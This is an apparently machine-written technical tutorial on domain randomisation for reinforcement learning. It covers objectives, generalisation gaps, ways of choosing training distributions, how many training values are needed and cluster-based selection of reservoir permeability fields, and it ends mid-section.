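# Domain randomisation in reinforcement learning: training over sampled environment parameters and testing on held-out ones

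## What it means to train on some settings and test on others

Domain randomisation is a way of training a controller in simulation when nobody knows exactly how the real system behaves. The designer trains the controller in many versions of the simulation, drawing uncertain quantities such as masses, friction coefficients and delays at random from plausible ranges, and then tests it on values it never trained on. Roboticists developed the technique to transfer controllers from simulators to hardware, but it suits any simulated system with uncertain physics.

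Haridevan, Kang and Shan (September 2026) tested domain randomisation on a small scale in *GzDRL*, a paper on learning with the robot simulator Gazebo. They trained two controllers for a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that has to balance an inverted pendulum. One controller trained with fixed physics. For the other, they rescaled the mass, the inertia and the actuators' time constants (which measure how slowly the actuators respond to commands) every ten episodes, each by its own random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Both controllers then flew 1,000 episodes with randomised physics. The fixed-physics controller averaged 439.89 points and the randomised one 642.97, or 46% more. During training, the fixed-physics controller had scored higher, with 427.98 points against 398.45.

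The scores varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 175.97 for the fixed-physics controller and 232.07 for the randomised one. The 203-point difference between their averages is smaller than the randomised controller's standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the fixed-physics controller would score higher in about one in four randomly paired episodes. A thousand episodes are enough to estimate both averages precisely, but they cannot show how much a second training run would have changed them. The test also drew new values from the same range as training, so it supports claims about errors of up to 10% in these quantities, but not about a drone 20% heavier than its designer believed.

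### A family of environments and one policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives a description of the environment's state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit or a failure, and its return is its total reward. A simulator stands in for the physical system by computing the next state from the current state and an action.

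The simulator needs some numbers that the designer does not know exactly. These are the environment parameters. A parameter value, written $\xi$, is one complete setting of all of them, whether a single friction coefficient, a list of scale factors as in the quadrotor experiment, or a map of permeability through a body of rock. Each $\xi$ fixes one environment, so the simulator defines a family of environments indexed by $\xi$. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this family a contextual Markov decision process and require $\xi$ to stay constant within an episode. This requirement separates unknown constants, such as a mass, from noise, such as gusts of wind that change from moment to moment. Because the mass stays the same throughout an episode, a policy with memory can in principle work it out from how the system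 responds.

The expected return of a policy $\pi$ on one parameter value is

$$J(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and the expectation averages over random starting states and any other chance in the simulator or the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises this quantity for a single $\xi$. Domain randomisation adds an uncertainty distribution $p(\xi)$, which expresses what the designer does not know, and looks for the policy that solves

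$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2022) point out in their review, *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations*, that the outer expectation is the key difference from the standard problem. In practice, the program approximates this expectation by repeatedly drawing a parameter value, running an episode and updating the policy. (Most training algorithms also discount later rewards slightly, which the formulas leave out.) The policy usually does not receive $\xi$ as an input, so one set of network weights has to work for the whole family.

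Robust reinforcement learning in the strict sense has a different aim. It maximises the return on the worst parameter value in a set $\Xi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi} J(\pi,\xi).$$

Suppose there are two equally likely parameter values. Policy A earns a return of 1,000 on the first and 200 on the second, while policy B earns 550 and 500. Domain randomisation maximises the average return, so it selects A, which averages 600 against B's 525. The worst-case criterion selects B because its lowest return is higher. This criterion requires only the set of possible values, not their probabilities, but one implausible value in the set can determine which policy is chosen. It also requires its own training methods, some of which train the policy against a learned adversary. Papers on domain randomisation often call their policies robust, generally meaning that they perform well on average rather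 than in the worst case.

An average score can hide poor performance in some settings. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained policies for Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with friction scaled by 0.1 to 0.9 and mass by 0.5 to 1.5, and scored them on those same ranges. Over ten training runs, the randomised policies averaged 3,864, while policies trained with no randomisation averaged 5,659. The randomised policies had learned to run well at low friction but did worse elsewhere. The objective of maximising the average does not fully explain this, because randomised training could have chosen the unrandomised policies, which had a higher average. It had therefore evidently failed to find the best policy by its own criterion. Vinitsky and colleagues also suspect that the optimisation was difficult, and when they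 moved the friction range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation gave the most robust policy of those they compared.

In the first Half Cheetah experiment, the policy did badly on many validation settings even though the randomised range covered all of them. This counts against a common explanation of the method. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* that a policy will be able to perform in the target environment if the randomised range covers the target's true dynamics.

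### Training return, held-out return and the generalisation gap

Let $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ be the training set, the parameter values on which the program updates the policy, and let $\xi'_1,\dots,\xi'_M$ be the held-out set, on which it never does. Then

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(\pi,\xi_i),\qquad J_{\text{held}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}J(\pi,\xi'_j),$$

$$\text{generalisation gap}=J_{\text{train}}(\pi)-J_{\text{held}}(\pi).$$

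Experimenters divide the held-out values into a validation set and a test set. They use the validation set to choose hyperparameters (settings of the learning algorithm, such as its step size) or to decide when to stop training, and the test set only for the final score. Held-out values may come from the same distribution as the training values or from outside it.

Training return alone cannot show that a policy is robust. This is clearest for a fixed-setting policy, which is trained on a single parameter value, because its training return gives no information about its performance at any other value. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained fixed-setting policies on four standard simulated control tasks and tested them on 100 unseen parameter values, scaling two physical quantities in each task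 by factors between 0.1 and 3. For comparison, they trained policies by domain randomisation over 26 values from the same range.

| Task | Quantities varied | Fixed-setting policy, test return | Domain randomisation, test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | mass, gravity | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 |
| Hopper | mass, friction | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 |
| HalfCheetah | mass, friction | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 |
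| Ant | mass, friction | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 |

On the training value, the fixed-setting policies improved steadily and then levelled off, so their learning curves did not show that they would do worse on other values. The figures are means and standard deviations over only five training runs per method. The difference between methods is clear for the inverted pendulum but much less certain for Ant, where it is not much larger than the spread between runs. The randomised policies also trained for 50 million steps rather than 30 million, although Usaratniwart and colleagues report that the fixed-setting policies had stopped improving by the end of their training.

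With more than one training value the problem shrinks but does not go away. Before training, the average return on $N$ randomly drawn values is a fair estimate of the average over the whole distribution. After training it no longer is, because the program has chosen the policy to do well on exactly those values. Write $J_p(\pi)$ for the average over the whole distribution, $\pi^*$ for the policy that maximises it, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that maximises the return on the training set. By definition $J_{\text{train}}(\hat\pi)\ge J_{\text{train}}(\pi^*)$. Averaged over all the training sets that chance might have supplied, the right-hand side equals $J_p(\pi^*)$, which is at least $J_p(\hat\pi)$. So

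$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{train}}(\hat\pi)\big]\;\ge\; J_p(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[J_p(\hat\pi)\big],$$

and training return is, on average, too optimistic. Muratore and colleagues describe a measure of this optimism, the simulation optimisation bias, whose expected size falls as the number of training values grows. If every episode brings a new value, the bias all but disappears. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws the line in the same place: with unlimited training environments the difficulty is optimisation, and with a finite number it is also generalisation to unseen ones.

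The generalisation gap can be misleading. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random earns about the same reward everywhere, so its gap is near zero. A held-out set that happens to be easier than the training set can also hide a real failure. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging mainly by performance on the held-out environments and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate two algorithms whose test scores are close.

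The training and test scores must also be measured in the same way. In the quadrotor experiment, subtracting the published test scores from the training scores gives a gap of −12 for the fixed-physics policy and −245 for the randomised one. These gaps are more likely to be negative because the training scores average over the learning process, including early episodes when the policies were still poor and were trying random actions, than because the policies did better on unfamiliar physics. A usable gap requires scoring the finished policy, with its weights frozen, in the same way on both sets of settings. The two training scores are also hard to compare with each other, since one comes from a single setting and the other from many. Haridevan and colleagues interpret the randomised policy's lower training score as a sign of more conservative learning, but it may only reflect a harder mix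 of episodes.

### From noisy simulators to randomised physics

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey used a genetic algorithm to evolve neural networks that steered a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They ran the simulator with no noise, with the noise they had measured on the real robot's sensors and motors, and with double that amount. They then loaded the networks onto the real robot and judged by eye how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The match was closest for networks evolved with the measured noise.

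Two years later, in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) separated the features of a simulation that have a counterpart in reality from those that exist only because the program needs some value there. He proposed varying the real features slightly and the artificial ones so heavily that no successful controller can rely on them. He hypothesised that controllers which succeed reliably under these conditions will work on the real robot, however crude the simulator is. He supported this with two tasks on real robots, one of which was to steer towards a triangle rather than a square.

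Domain randomisation took its present form in 2017. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table, using crude renderings with random textures, lights and camera positions. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with an error of 0.3 to 0.5 cm on its simulated training images. This was still accurate enough for a robot arm to use the network for grasping.

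In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomised the simulated physics used to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. The simulator varied 95 parameters, including masses, friction, damping and the delay between actions. On the real arm, the best randomised policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, and a policy trained without randomisation succeeded in none of 10. The better policy also had a memory, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomisation. A randomised policy with the same memoryless type of network as the unrandomised one succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. The unrandomised policy had succeeded in 51% of simulated episodes with random dynamics, so even a test on varied simulations overestimated its performance on the robot.

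Later work extended the method to a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube, and widened the randomisation ranges as the policy improved. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, also describes work from 2018 in which randomising the dynamics was not enough to transfer a policy from simulation to four-legged robots. The researchers first had to improve their model of the actuators, and then randomise only what remained uncertain.

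## Setting the ranges and drawing the training values

The designer first chooses which simulator parameters to randomise. A parameter is worth randomising if its real value is uncertain and a plausible error in it would change the policy's return. To check the effect on return, the designer can test a trained policy while varying one parameter at a time and see where performance drops. Muratore, Treede and colleagues, in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, ran such sweeps on a simulated robot arm that balances a ball on a plate. Their randomised policy coped with every ball mass they tried but was much more sensitive to the position of the ball's centre of mass. They also varied parameters in pairs and found failures that depended on the combination, such as when both friction coefficients were high or when a very slippery plate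 coincided with a long delay before each action took effect.

Randomising every parameter to be safe can make training much longer. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that the amount of training a policy needs can grow exponentially with the number of randomised parameters.

The designer also has to decide whether the parameters vary together. Drawing each one independently is simplest but can produce combinations that never occur, such as a large building with the heat capacity of a small one. Measurements can also create correlations between parameters. In *BayesSim*, Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019) tried to infer a pole's length and mass from its motion on a cart, and found that a long, light pole and a short, heavy one could explain the same motion. Independent draws would include long, heavy poles, which the measurements had already made unlikely.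 The problem is worst for a permeability map, where drawing neighbouring cells independently would produce random speckle that looks nothing like rock.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

The narrowest possible range is a single value. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained two controllers for a simulated heating system, one on a single building zone and one on randomised zones. Both had a memory, so both could in principle adapt to an unfamiliar zone. On the single zone, a combined measure of energy use, discomfort and equipment strain was 8.7% higher with the randomised controller than with the specialised one. On another zone with different physics, it was 51.4% lower. The comparison rests on one zone of each kind, but it shows the usual trade-off, in which randomisation slightly worsens performance in the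 expected setting but protects against being wrong about that setting.

A wide range does the most harm when the policy cannot correct its actions. Ramos and colleagues compared two tasks for a simulated robot arm, with friction drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1.0. Uniform randomisation worked very well in the first task, where the arm pushed an object to a target and could keep adjusting. In the second, the arm had to slide a puck to a target out of reach, usually with one stroke. The right stroke depends on the friction, but the policy gets no information about the friction until the puck has gone. It could only learn a compromise stroke, which did poorly at every friction value. A narrower distribution around the true friction gave better results near that value.

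Mehta and colleagues compared training ranges in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to land softly. They changed only the strength of the main engine, which is 13 by default, and tested the policies on strengths from 8 to 20. Weak engines make the task harder. A policy trained only at 13 failed at the weak end, and so did a policy trained on uniform draws from 8 to 20. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did best, although three-quarters of the test range lay outside its training range. Only a quarter of the uniform draws had come from this harder range, where the policy needed practice.

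The best distribution to train on may differ from the uncertainty distribution. The test should still use the uncertainty distribution, because it represents what the designer believes about the real system.

When Mehta and colleagues extended the range to start at 6 instead of 8, their method, which concentrates on difficult values, produced degenerate policies. Below a strength of about 8, the lander almost always hits the ground too fast whatever the policy does, so training there is wasted. A designer can look for such values in advance by training a fixed-setting policy at each end of the range. If even that policy fails, the value is probably useless for training. The real system might still have that value, though, in which case removing it from the test as well would hide a risk.

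### Setting the distribution by hand

Most designers set the ranges by judgement and then adjust them. Ramos and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which the designer trains a policy, tries it on the real robot and, if it fails, changes the ranges to cover the conditions the robot met. This is reasonable engineering, but it uses the robot as a validation set, so the trial in which the policy finally succeeds is not an independent test.

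Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, automated the choice of training distribution. They trained in one physics simulator and used another as the target, in place of the real world. The training distribution had a mean and a variance for each parameter. Their program trained a policy on a candidate distribution, scored the policy in the target simulator and used the score to propose a better distribution. Over five runs, this raised the return on the target by an average of 102% for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 80% for Walker, a two-legged one. The smallest gains were 28% for Hopper and 19% for Walker.

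These gains are large partly because the starting point was crude, with a variance of 1 for every mass, damping coefficient and gravity constant. They show that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but not that a search beats an expert's ranges. Vuong and colleagues also measured the gains in the same simulator that had guided the search, which provides little evidence that the gains would carry over to a third system.

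### Inferring the distribution from measurements

Measurements of the real system can narrow the distribution before training begins. The difficulty is that a simulator computes motion from parameters, whereas the designer has recorded a motion and wants the parameters. BayesSim, the method of Ramos and colleagues, learns the reverse mapping from examples. It works as follows:

1. Draw many parameter values from a broad initial distribution, run the simulator on each, and reduce every recorded trajectory to a few summary statistics.
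2. Train a model that takes the statistics as input and outputs a probability distribution over parameter values. The distribution is a mixture of bell curves, so it can have several peaks.
3. Feed in the statistics of the real trajectory. The output is the inferred distribution.
4. Train the policy on values drawn from that distribution.

The method treats the simulator as a black box, so the designer doesn't need its equations. How much it narrows the uncertainty depends on how much information the recorded motion contains about the parameter. For the sliding puck, Ramos and colleagues report an average log density of 2.39 at the true friction. This is a density of about 11, compared with about 1.1 for the uniform range, so the inference made the true value roughly ten times more probable. For the length of the pole, the density is 0.54, compared with 0.53 for the uniform range, which is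 almost no gain. That fits the ambiguity between length and mass, since a recording can narrow down their combination much more than either one alone.

The "real" trajectories in these experiments came from the simulator itself, run with known parameters. This meant the inferred parameters could be checked against the true ones, but it also guaranteed that some parameter value could reproduce the data exactly. For a real robot, there may be no such value, and the inferred distribution can then be narrow and wrong.

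Kamaras and Ramamoorthy (2025), in *A Distributional Treatment of Real2Sim2Real for Object-Centric Agent Adaptation*, tried a version of BayesSim on physical objects. They cast four silicone strips of different lengths and softness, and had a robot arm hold each strip by one end and bring the whole strip close to a target. They inferred a distribution over length and stiffness for each strip from one camera recording. The inference distinguished the strips well by softness but poorly by length. They then trained one policy on each of the four inferred distributions, one on a uniform distribution, and one with the parameters fixed at the middle of the range. They ran each of the six policies four times on each strip, for a total of 96 deployments.

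The six policies moved differently. For example, the policy for the longest and softest kind of strip kept the gripper higher above the table. But all six, including the uniform and fixed-setting policies, earned similar rewards. Kamaras and Ramamoorthy suggest that their reward, which measures only closeness to the target, missed useful differences in the motion. That may be right, but the experiment still gives no evidence that inferring the distribution improved performance. Because the fixed-setting policy did about as well as the others, the experiment also cannot show much about the benefit of any randomisation.

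### Learning the distribution during training

The distribution can also change as the policy improves, without data from the real system. Boitel and Zhang trained their heating controller this way. Their simulated zones have 25 parameters, covering the building, the heat pump and the thermostat's control loop. They represent the joint distribution of these parameters with a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its density computable. Unlike independent ranges, a flow can represent correlations between parameters and distributions with several separate peaks.

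The program alternates between training the policy on zones drawn from the flow and updating the flow. For the update, it draws candidate zones across the whole permitted space and gives each the score

$$U(\xi)=J(\pi,\xi)-\lambda_1 C(\xi)-\lambda_2\log q(\xi),$$

where $q$ is the current training distribution, $C$ is a penalty for physically implausible or uncontrollable zones, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The program then shifts the flow towards high-scoring candidates, while limiting how far it can move in one update. The return enters with a plus sign, so the method favours zones that the policy already handles well. The last term pulls the other way, towards zones that the flow rarely produces, and the distribution spreads as the policy improves.

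On the zone with different physics, the resulting controller's cost was 46.6% higher than that of model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model and had the exact one in this test. By the published percentages, the controller trained without randomisation had about three times the cost of model predictive control. The gain from randomising is therefore substantial, but how much of it comes from the flow is unknown because Boitel and Zhang did not compare the flow with uniform randomisation over the same 25 parameters.

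Ray (2026), in *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies*, did make that comparison, with a simpler scheme. Training starts near the easiest setting, and the program raises the upper limit of each parameter as learning proceeds. It writes each training value as

$$\xi=\xi_{\min}+z\,(\xi_{\text{upper}}-\xi_{\min}),\qquad z\sim U[0,1],$$

and uses the value network, the part of the learning algorithm that predicts future reward, to estimate how the expected return would change if the upper limit moved. If a higher limit would lower the return, which means harder environments, the program raises it. Limits never come down. The policy receives the parameters as inputs, which makes the problem easier than the usual one in which it has to do without them.

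Ray trained each method five times and tested the policies on 500 environments drawn uniformly from the full range. The two tasks were driving a car round tracks with varying bends and obstacles, and walking on two legs over terrain with varying friction, pits and slopes.

| Training values | Car racing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest setting only | 540 ± 178 | 90 ± 144 |
| Uniform over the full range | 557 ± 174 | 111 ± 132 |
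| Upper limits raised on a fixed schedule | 617 ± 166 | 117 ± 142 |
| Only the hardest part of the current range | 500 ± 160 | 93 ± 139 |
| Ray's method | 448 ± 122 | 127 ± 136 |
| Ray's method with a penalty on abrupt changes | 650 ± 134 | 112 ± 131 |

A version of Ray's method scored best on each task, but the version that scored best at walking came last at car racing. Someone with a new task would not know which version to use, and choosing by test score turns the test set into a validation set. Raising the limits on a fixed schedule is a sensible thing to try first, because it doesn't require this choice and gave about two-thirds of the improvement over uniform sampling in car racing.

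### Fresh draws, fixed lists and weighted draws

The simplest procedure is to draw a new value from the distribution at the start of every episode. The policy then rarely trains on the same value twice, so it cannot memorise a fixed list of values. Mehta and colleagues describe this procedure, with uniform draws, as the most common form of domain randomisation.

A fixed list of parameter values makes sense when changing the parameters is slow. Kamaras and Ramamoorthy found that altering the stiffness of a soft object meant restarting the whole simulation, so they ran 12 simulations in parallel, each with its own value. Those 12 values represent the distribution throughout training, so one unrepresentative draw makes up a twelfth of the policy's experience. They reduced this risk with a low-variance sampling method, which spreads the draws over the components of the inferred distribution.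 Clustering is another way to choose a short list.

Weighted sampling trains the policy more on some parameter values than on others. In Active Domain Randomization, Mehta and colleagues used a set of small learned samplers to propose the values. The policy ran in each proposed environment and in a reference environment with default settings. A classifier then predicted which of the two each recorded motion came from, and the samplers earned a reward when the prediction was correct. The idea is that a policy is probably performing poorly when it behaves differently from how it does in the reference environment. In LunarLander, the samplers came to favour weak engines, and the policy performed nearly as well as the one trained on the hand-picked engine-strength range of 8 to 11. On two real robot arms, the policies did as well as or better than those trained with uniform sampling, and their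 results varied less.

However, different behaviour doesn't always mean there is a problem, because a good policy should behave differently when the engine is weak. If a value makes the task impossible, the behaviour also stays different however long the policy trains on it, which may be why the method went wrong when the range started at 6.

Return can also measure difficulty, but using it means simulating many values only to discard the easy ones. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, instead train a small network on past episodes to predict how badly the policy will do on a given value. At each step the program draws a large pool of candidate values, predicts the result for each without simulating it, and trains the policy on those with the worst predictions. It also favours candidates whose prediction is uncertain, so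 that it doesn't keep choosing the same few.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on LunarLander with engine strengths from 4 to 20. Mehta and colleagues found strengths below 7.5 unsolvable, so if the two set-ups match, more than a fifth of this range was unsolvable. Another method simulated twice as many values as it needed and trained on the half where the agent did worse. It was meant to improve the average return on the hardest 10% of values, but its return there was among the lowest of all the methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to frequent sampling of unsolvable values. Their own method scored over 20% higher than uniform sampling on the hardest values and took about as long to run. Its predictions were only roughly right, as their correlation with the true results peaked above 0.6 and settled near 0.3.

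Active Domain Randomization and Model Predictive Task Sampling concentrate training on hard values, whereas the heating controller's distribution starts from values the policy can already handle. Ray's results suggest that easy values should stay in the mixture, since training only on the hardest part of the current range did much worse than training on all of it. In LunarLander, training on the hardest solvable values was enough. The difference is probably whether skill at hard values carries over to easy ones. A policy that can land with a weak engine can also land with a strong one, but a policy trained only on twisting, cluttered tracks may not drive well on a clear one. A designer can check this by scoring the policy separately on the easy and hard parts of the validation set.

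### How many values are enough

As the previous section showed, training return on a fixed list is too optimistic on average. Part of that optimism is the simulation optimisation bias, the average amount by which the best return achievable on $N$ sampled values exceeds the best achievable on the whole distribution:

$$B_N=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J(\pi,\xi_i)\Big]-\max_\pi J_p(\pi)\;\ge\;0.$$

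The earlier example of two policies illustrates its size. Policy A earns 1,000 or 200, depending on which of two equally likely values it meets, and policy B earns 550 or 500 on the same values. Suppose training draws $N$ values and keeps whichever policy does better on them. With one draw, training is equally likely to keep A with a return of 1,000 or B with a return of 500. The average training return is therefore 750, although neither policy averages more than 600 over the two values.

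| Values drawn | Average training return | Bias | Average return of the chosen policy on the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 150 | 562.5 |
| 2 | 675 | 75 | 581.25 |
| 3 | 656.25 | 56.25 | 562.5 |

With ten draws, the bias is down to about 18. It can never grow as $N$ grows, as Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, show with a short argument. Take $N+1$ values and leave out each in turn, which gives $N+1$ smaller sets of $N$ values. The average over all the values equals the average over the smaller sets:

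$$\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N+1}J(\pi,\xi_i)=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N+1}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j\neq i}J(\pi,\xi_j)\Big).$$

A single policy used on several sets of parameter values cannot have a higher mean return than separate policies, each optimised for one set. The best average return on $N+1$ values is therefore at most the mean of the best returns on the sets of $N$ values formed by leaving one value out. The expected value of that mean is the expected best return on $N$ values, so the expected training optimum falls or stays level with each added value, while the true optimum does not change.

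The last column of the table shows what the argument leaves out. The chosen policy got worse on the whole distribution between two draws and three, even as the bias shrank. What the designer really wants to know is how far the chosen policy falls short of the best possible one. This is the optimality gap,

$$G(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_p(\pi')-J_p(\pi).$$

If training finds the best policy $\hat\pi$ for its list, training return exceeds true return by an average of $B_N+\mathbb{E}[G(\hat\pi)]$. With one draw in the example, that is 150 + 37.5 = 187.5 points. Real training algorithms often don't find that policy, which changes both quantities.

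SPOTA, short for Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment, uses an estimate of the optimality gap to decide when to stop adding values. (The 2018 conference paper on the method calls the gap itself the simulation optimisation bias, and the 2019 journal paper separates the two.) The procedure is:

1. Draw a set of parameter values and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets. On each, train a comparison policy, starting from the candidate's weights.
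3. On every new value, subtract the candidate's return from the comparison policy's, using the same starting states and the same noise for both. In the 2018 version, negative differences count as zero.
4. Resample the differences many times with replacement, a technique called bootstrapping, to obtain an upper confidence bound on their mean.
5. Stop if the bound is below a threshold that the designer has chosen. Otherwise enlarge the sets, for example by doubling them, and start again.

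The comparison policies have an advantage because they trained on the values used for scoring. If further training on those values barely helps, the candidate was already close to the best it could be. On the ball-balancing task, one trained policy had a bound of 55 points, on a scale where scores above 350 are excellent and scores below 100 are complete failure. Losing 55 points could turn an excellent policy into a good one.

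The guarantee holds only if each comparison policy is the best possible for its set, which a learning algorithm cannot ensure. If the algorithm gets stuck and fails to improve on the candidate, the differences are near zero and the procedure stops too early. The guarantee also covers only new values from the same distribution. With ten comparison policies, each trained on as many values as the candidate, only one-eleventh of the simulation goes into the policy that the designer will use. A plain held-out score needs far less simulation, but unlike SPOTA, it does not estimate how much better a policy could have done.

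Neither result shows how large $N$ has to be for a given problem. The best-known measurement comes from CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Test scores rose with the number of training levels. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and a gap between training and test scores was still visible at 16,000. These numbers don't carry over to a problem with two uncertain scale factors, because a level's layout can vary in many ways and the agent sees it on the screen, so it can memorise what to do in each level.

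Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, studied policies that adapt to a new environment after training on a finite number of others. They propose estimating a smooth distribution from the training values and training on draws from it, instead of on the values themselves. Their theoretical bounds depend on the distribution's dimension, which is the number of ways the environment can vary, and improve greatly if the values lie near a low-dimensional surface within a larger space. This supports adding small random variations around each value when a designer has only a short list of measurements, provided the results remain physically plausible.

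Drawing more training values cannot make up for a poor distribution, and how good the distribution can be depends on how much data there is from the real system. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which can be analysed exactly. With a suitably chosen distribution, the extra cost from not knowing the system shrinks at the best achievable rate as measurements accumulate. With few measurements, a controller designed for the worst case did better because it could stabilise the system despite a rough estimate. The result does not necessarily hold for neural-network policies or for systems with friction and contact.

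For most problems, the designer has to find the number of training values by experiment. If new values take little time or compute to produce, the designer can draw a fresh one every episode and doesn't need to choose a number. Otherwise, the designer can train on lists of different lengths, for example 10, 20, 40 and 80 values, with the same total number of training steps and several runs for each length, and score every policy on the same validation set. The list is long enough when doubling it no longer raises the validation return by more than the variation between runs. Each run should use a newly drawn list, because otherwise one lucky set of ten values could make ten look sufficient.

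## Selecting training values by clustering

When a designer can train on only a few values, drawing them at random is simple but often repeats some kinds of behaviour and misses others. Suppose a system can behave in 16 equally likely ways and the designer draws 16 values at random. Each kind of behaviour has a 36% chance of being missed, so between five and six of the 16 are missing on average. Clustering is meant to prevent these gaps. The designer draws many values, groups those that produce similar behaviour and trains on one value from each group.

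Dixit and ElSheikh (2022), in *Stochastic optimal well control in subsurface reservoirs using reinforcement learning*, used the method to train policies for a simulated oil reservoir. Water enters through some wells and pushes oil towards others, and the policy sets how far each well opens. The uncertain parameter is the permeability field, which describes how easily fluid flows through each part of the rock. Dixit and ElSheikh give two reasons for not drawing a new field in every episode. Training a policy for many fields takes more episodes than training one for a single field, and every episode is a computationally demanding simulation. Random draws also come mostly from the likely part of the distribution, which biases the policy towards it.

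The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the simulator takes as long to run a familiar field as a new one. Dixit and ElSheikh still ran 60,000 episodes per training run on their 16 fields, or about 3,750 per field. A short list saves simulations only if the policy learns in fewer episodes, which they did not test. The second reason also needs qualifying, because a policy meant to maximise average return should get most of its practice on likely values. The risk is that a short random list leaves out the unusual values altogether.

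### From a thousand draws to sixteen values

The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw $N$ parameter values from the uncertainty distribution. Dixit and ElSheikh drew 1,000 permeability fields.
2. Simulate each value under the same neutral controls. In the reservoir, this means keeping all the wells equally open.
3. Compute the distance between the simulated responses for every pair of values.
4. Place the $N$ values as points on a plane, so that the distances between points match the computed distances as closely as possible. This technique is called multidimensional scaling.
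5. Divide the points into clusters with the k-means algorithm.
6. In each cluster, keep the value whose point lies nearest the centre. This is the cluster's representative value.

The distance in step 3 is

$$D(\xi_i,\xi_j)=\sum_{x}\int_{0}^{T}\big[s(x,t;\xi_i)-s(x,t;\xi_j)\big]^2\,dt,$$

where $s(x,t;\xi)$ is the fraction of the fluid at place $x$ and time $t$ that is water, and the sum runs over a chosen set of places. Suppose water floods one of these places on day 40 in one field and on day 60 in another, and the fraction jumps from 0 to 1 each time. The two responses differ by 1 for 20 days, so this place adds 20 to the distance.

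K-means starts from $k$ trial centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance from the points to their centres,

$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i\in S_c}\lVert d_i-\mu_c\rVert^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the position of point $i$, $S_c$ is cluster $c$ and $\mu_c$ is its centre. The result can depend on the trial centres, so it is worth running the algorithm several times and keeping the best result. A centre is only an average position and usually matches no actual field, which is why step 6 is necessary.

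The published formula has no square root, so it does not give the ordinary distances that standard multidimensional scaling takes as input. For example, if three responses stay constant at 0, 1 and 2 for one unit of time, the formula gives 1 for each neighbouring pair and 4 for the outer pair. No three points can have these distances, because the route through the middle point would be shorter than the direct one. Taking the square root before scaling gives 1, 1 and 2, which fit on a line.

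Dixit and ElSheikh used 16 clusters. At the start of each episode, their program picks one of the 16 representatives uniformly at random. The thousand neutral simulations used for the selection add less than 2% to the 60,000 episodes of a single training run.

### Why the distance is between responses

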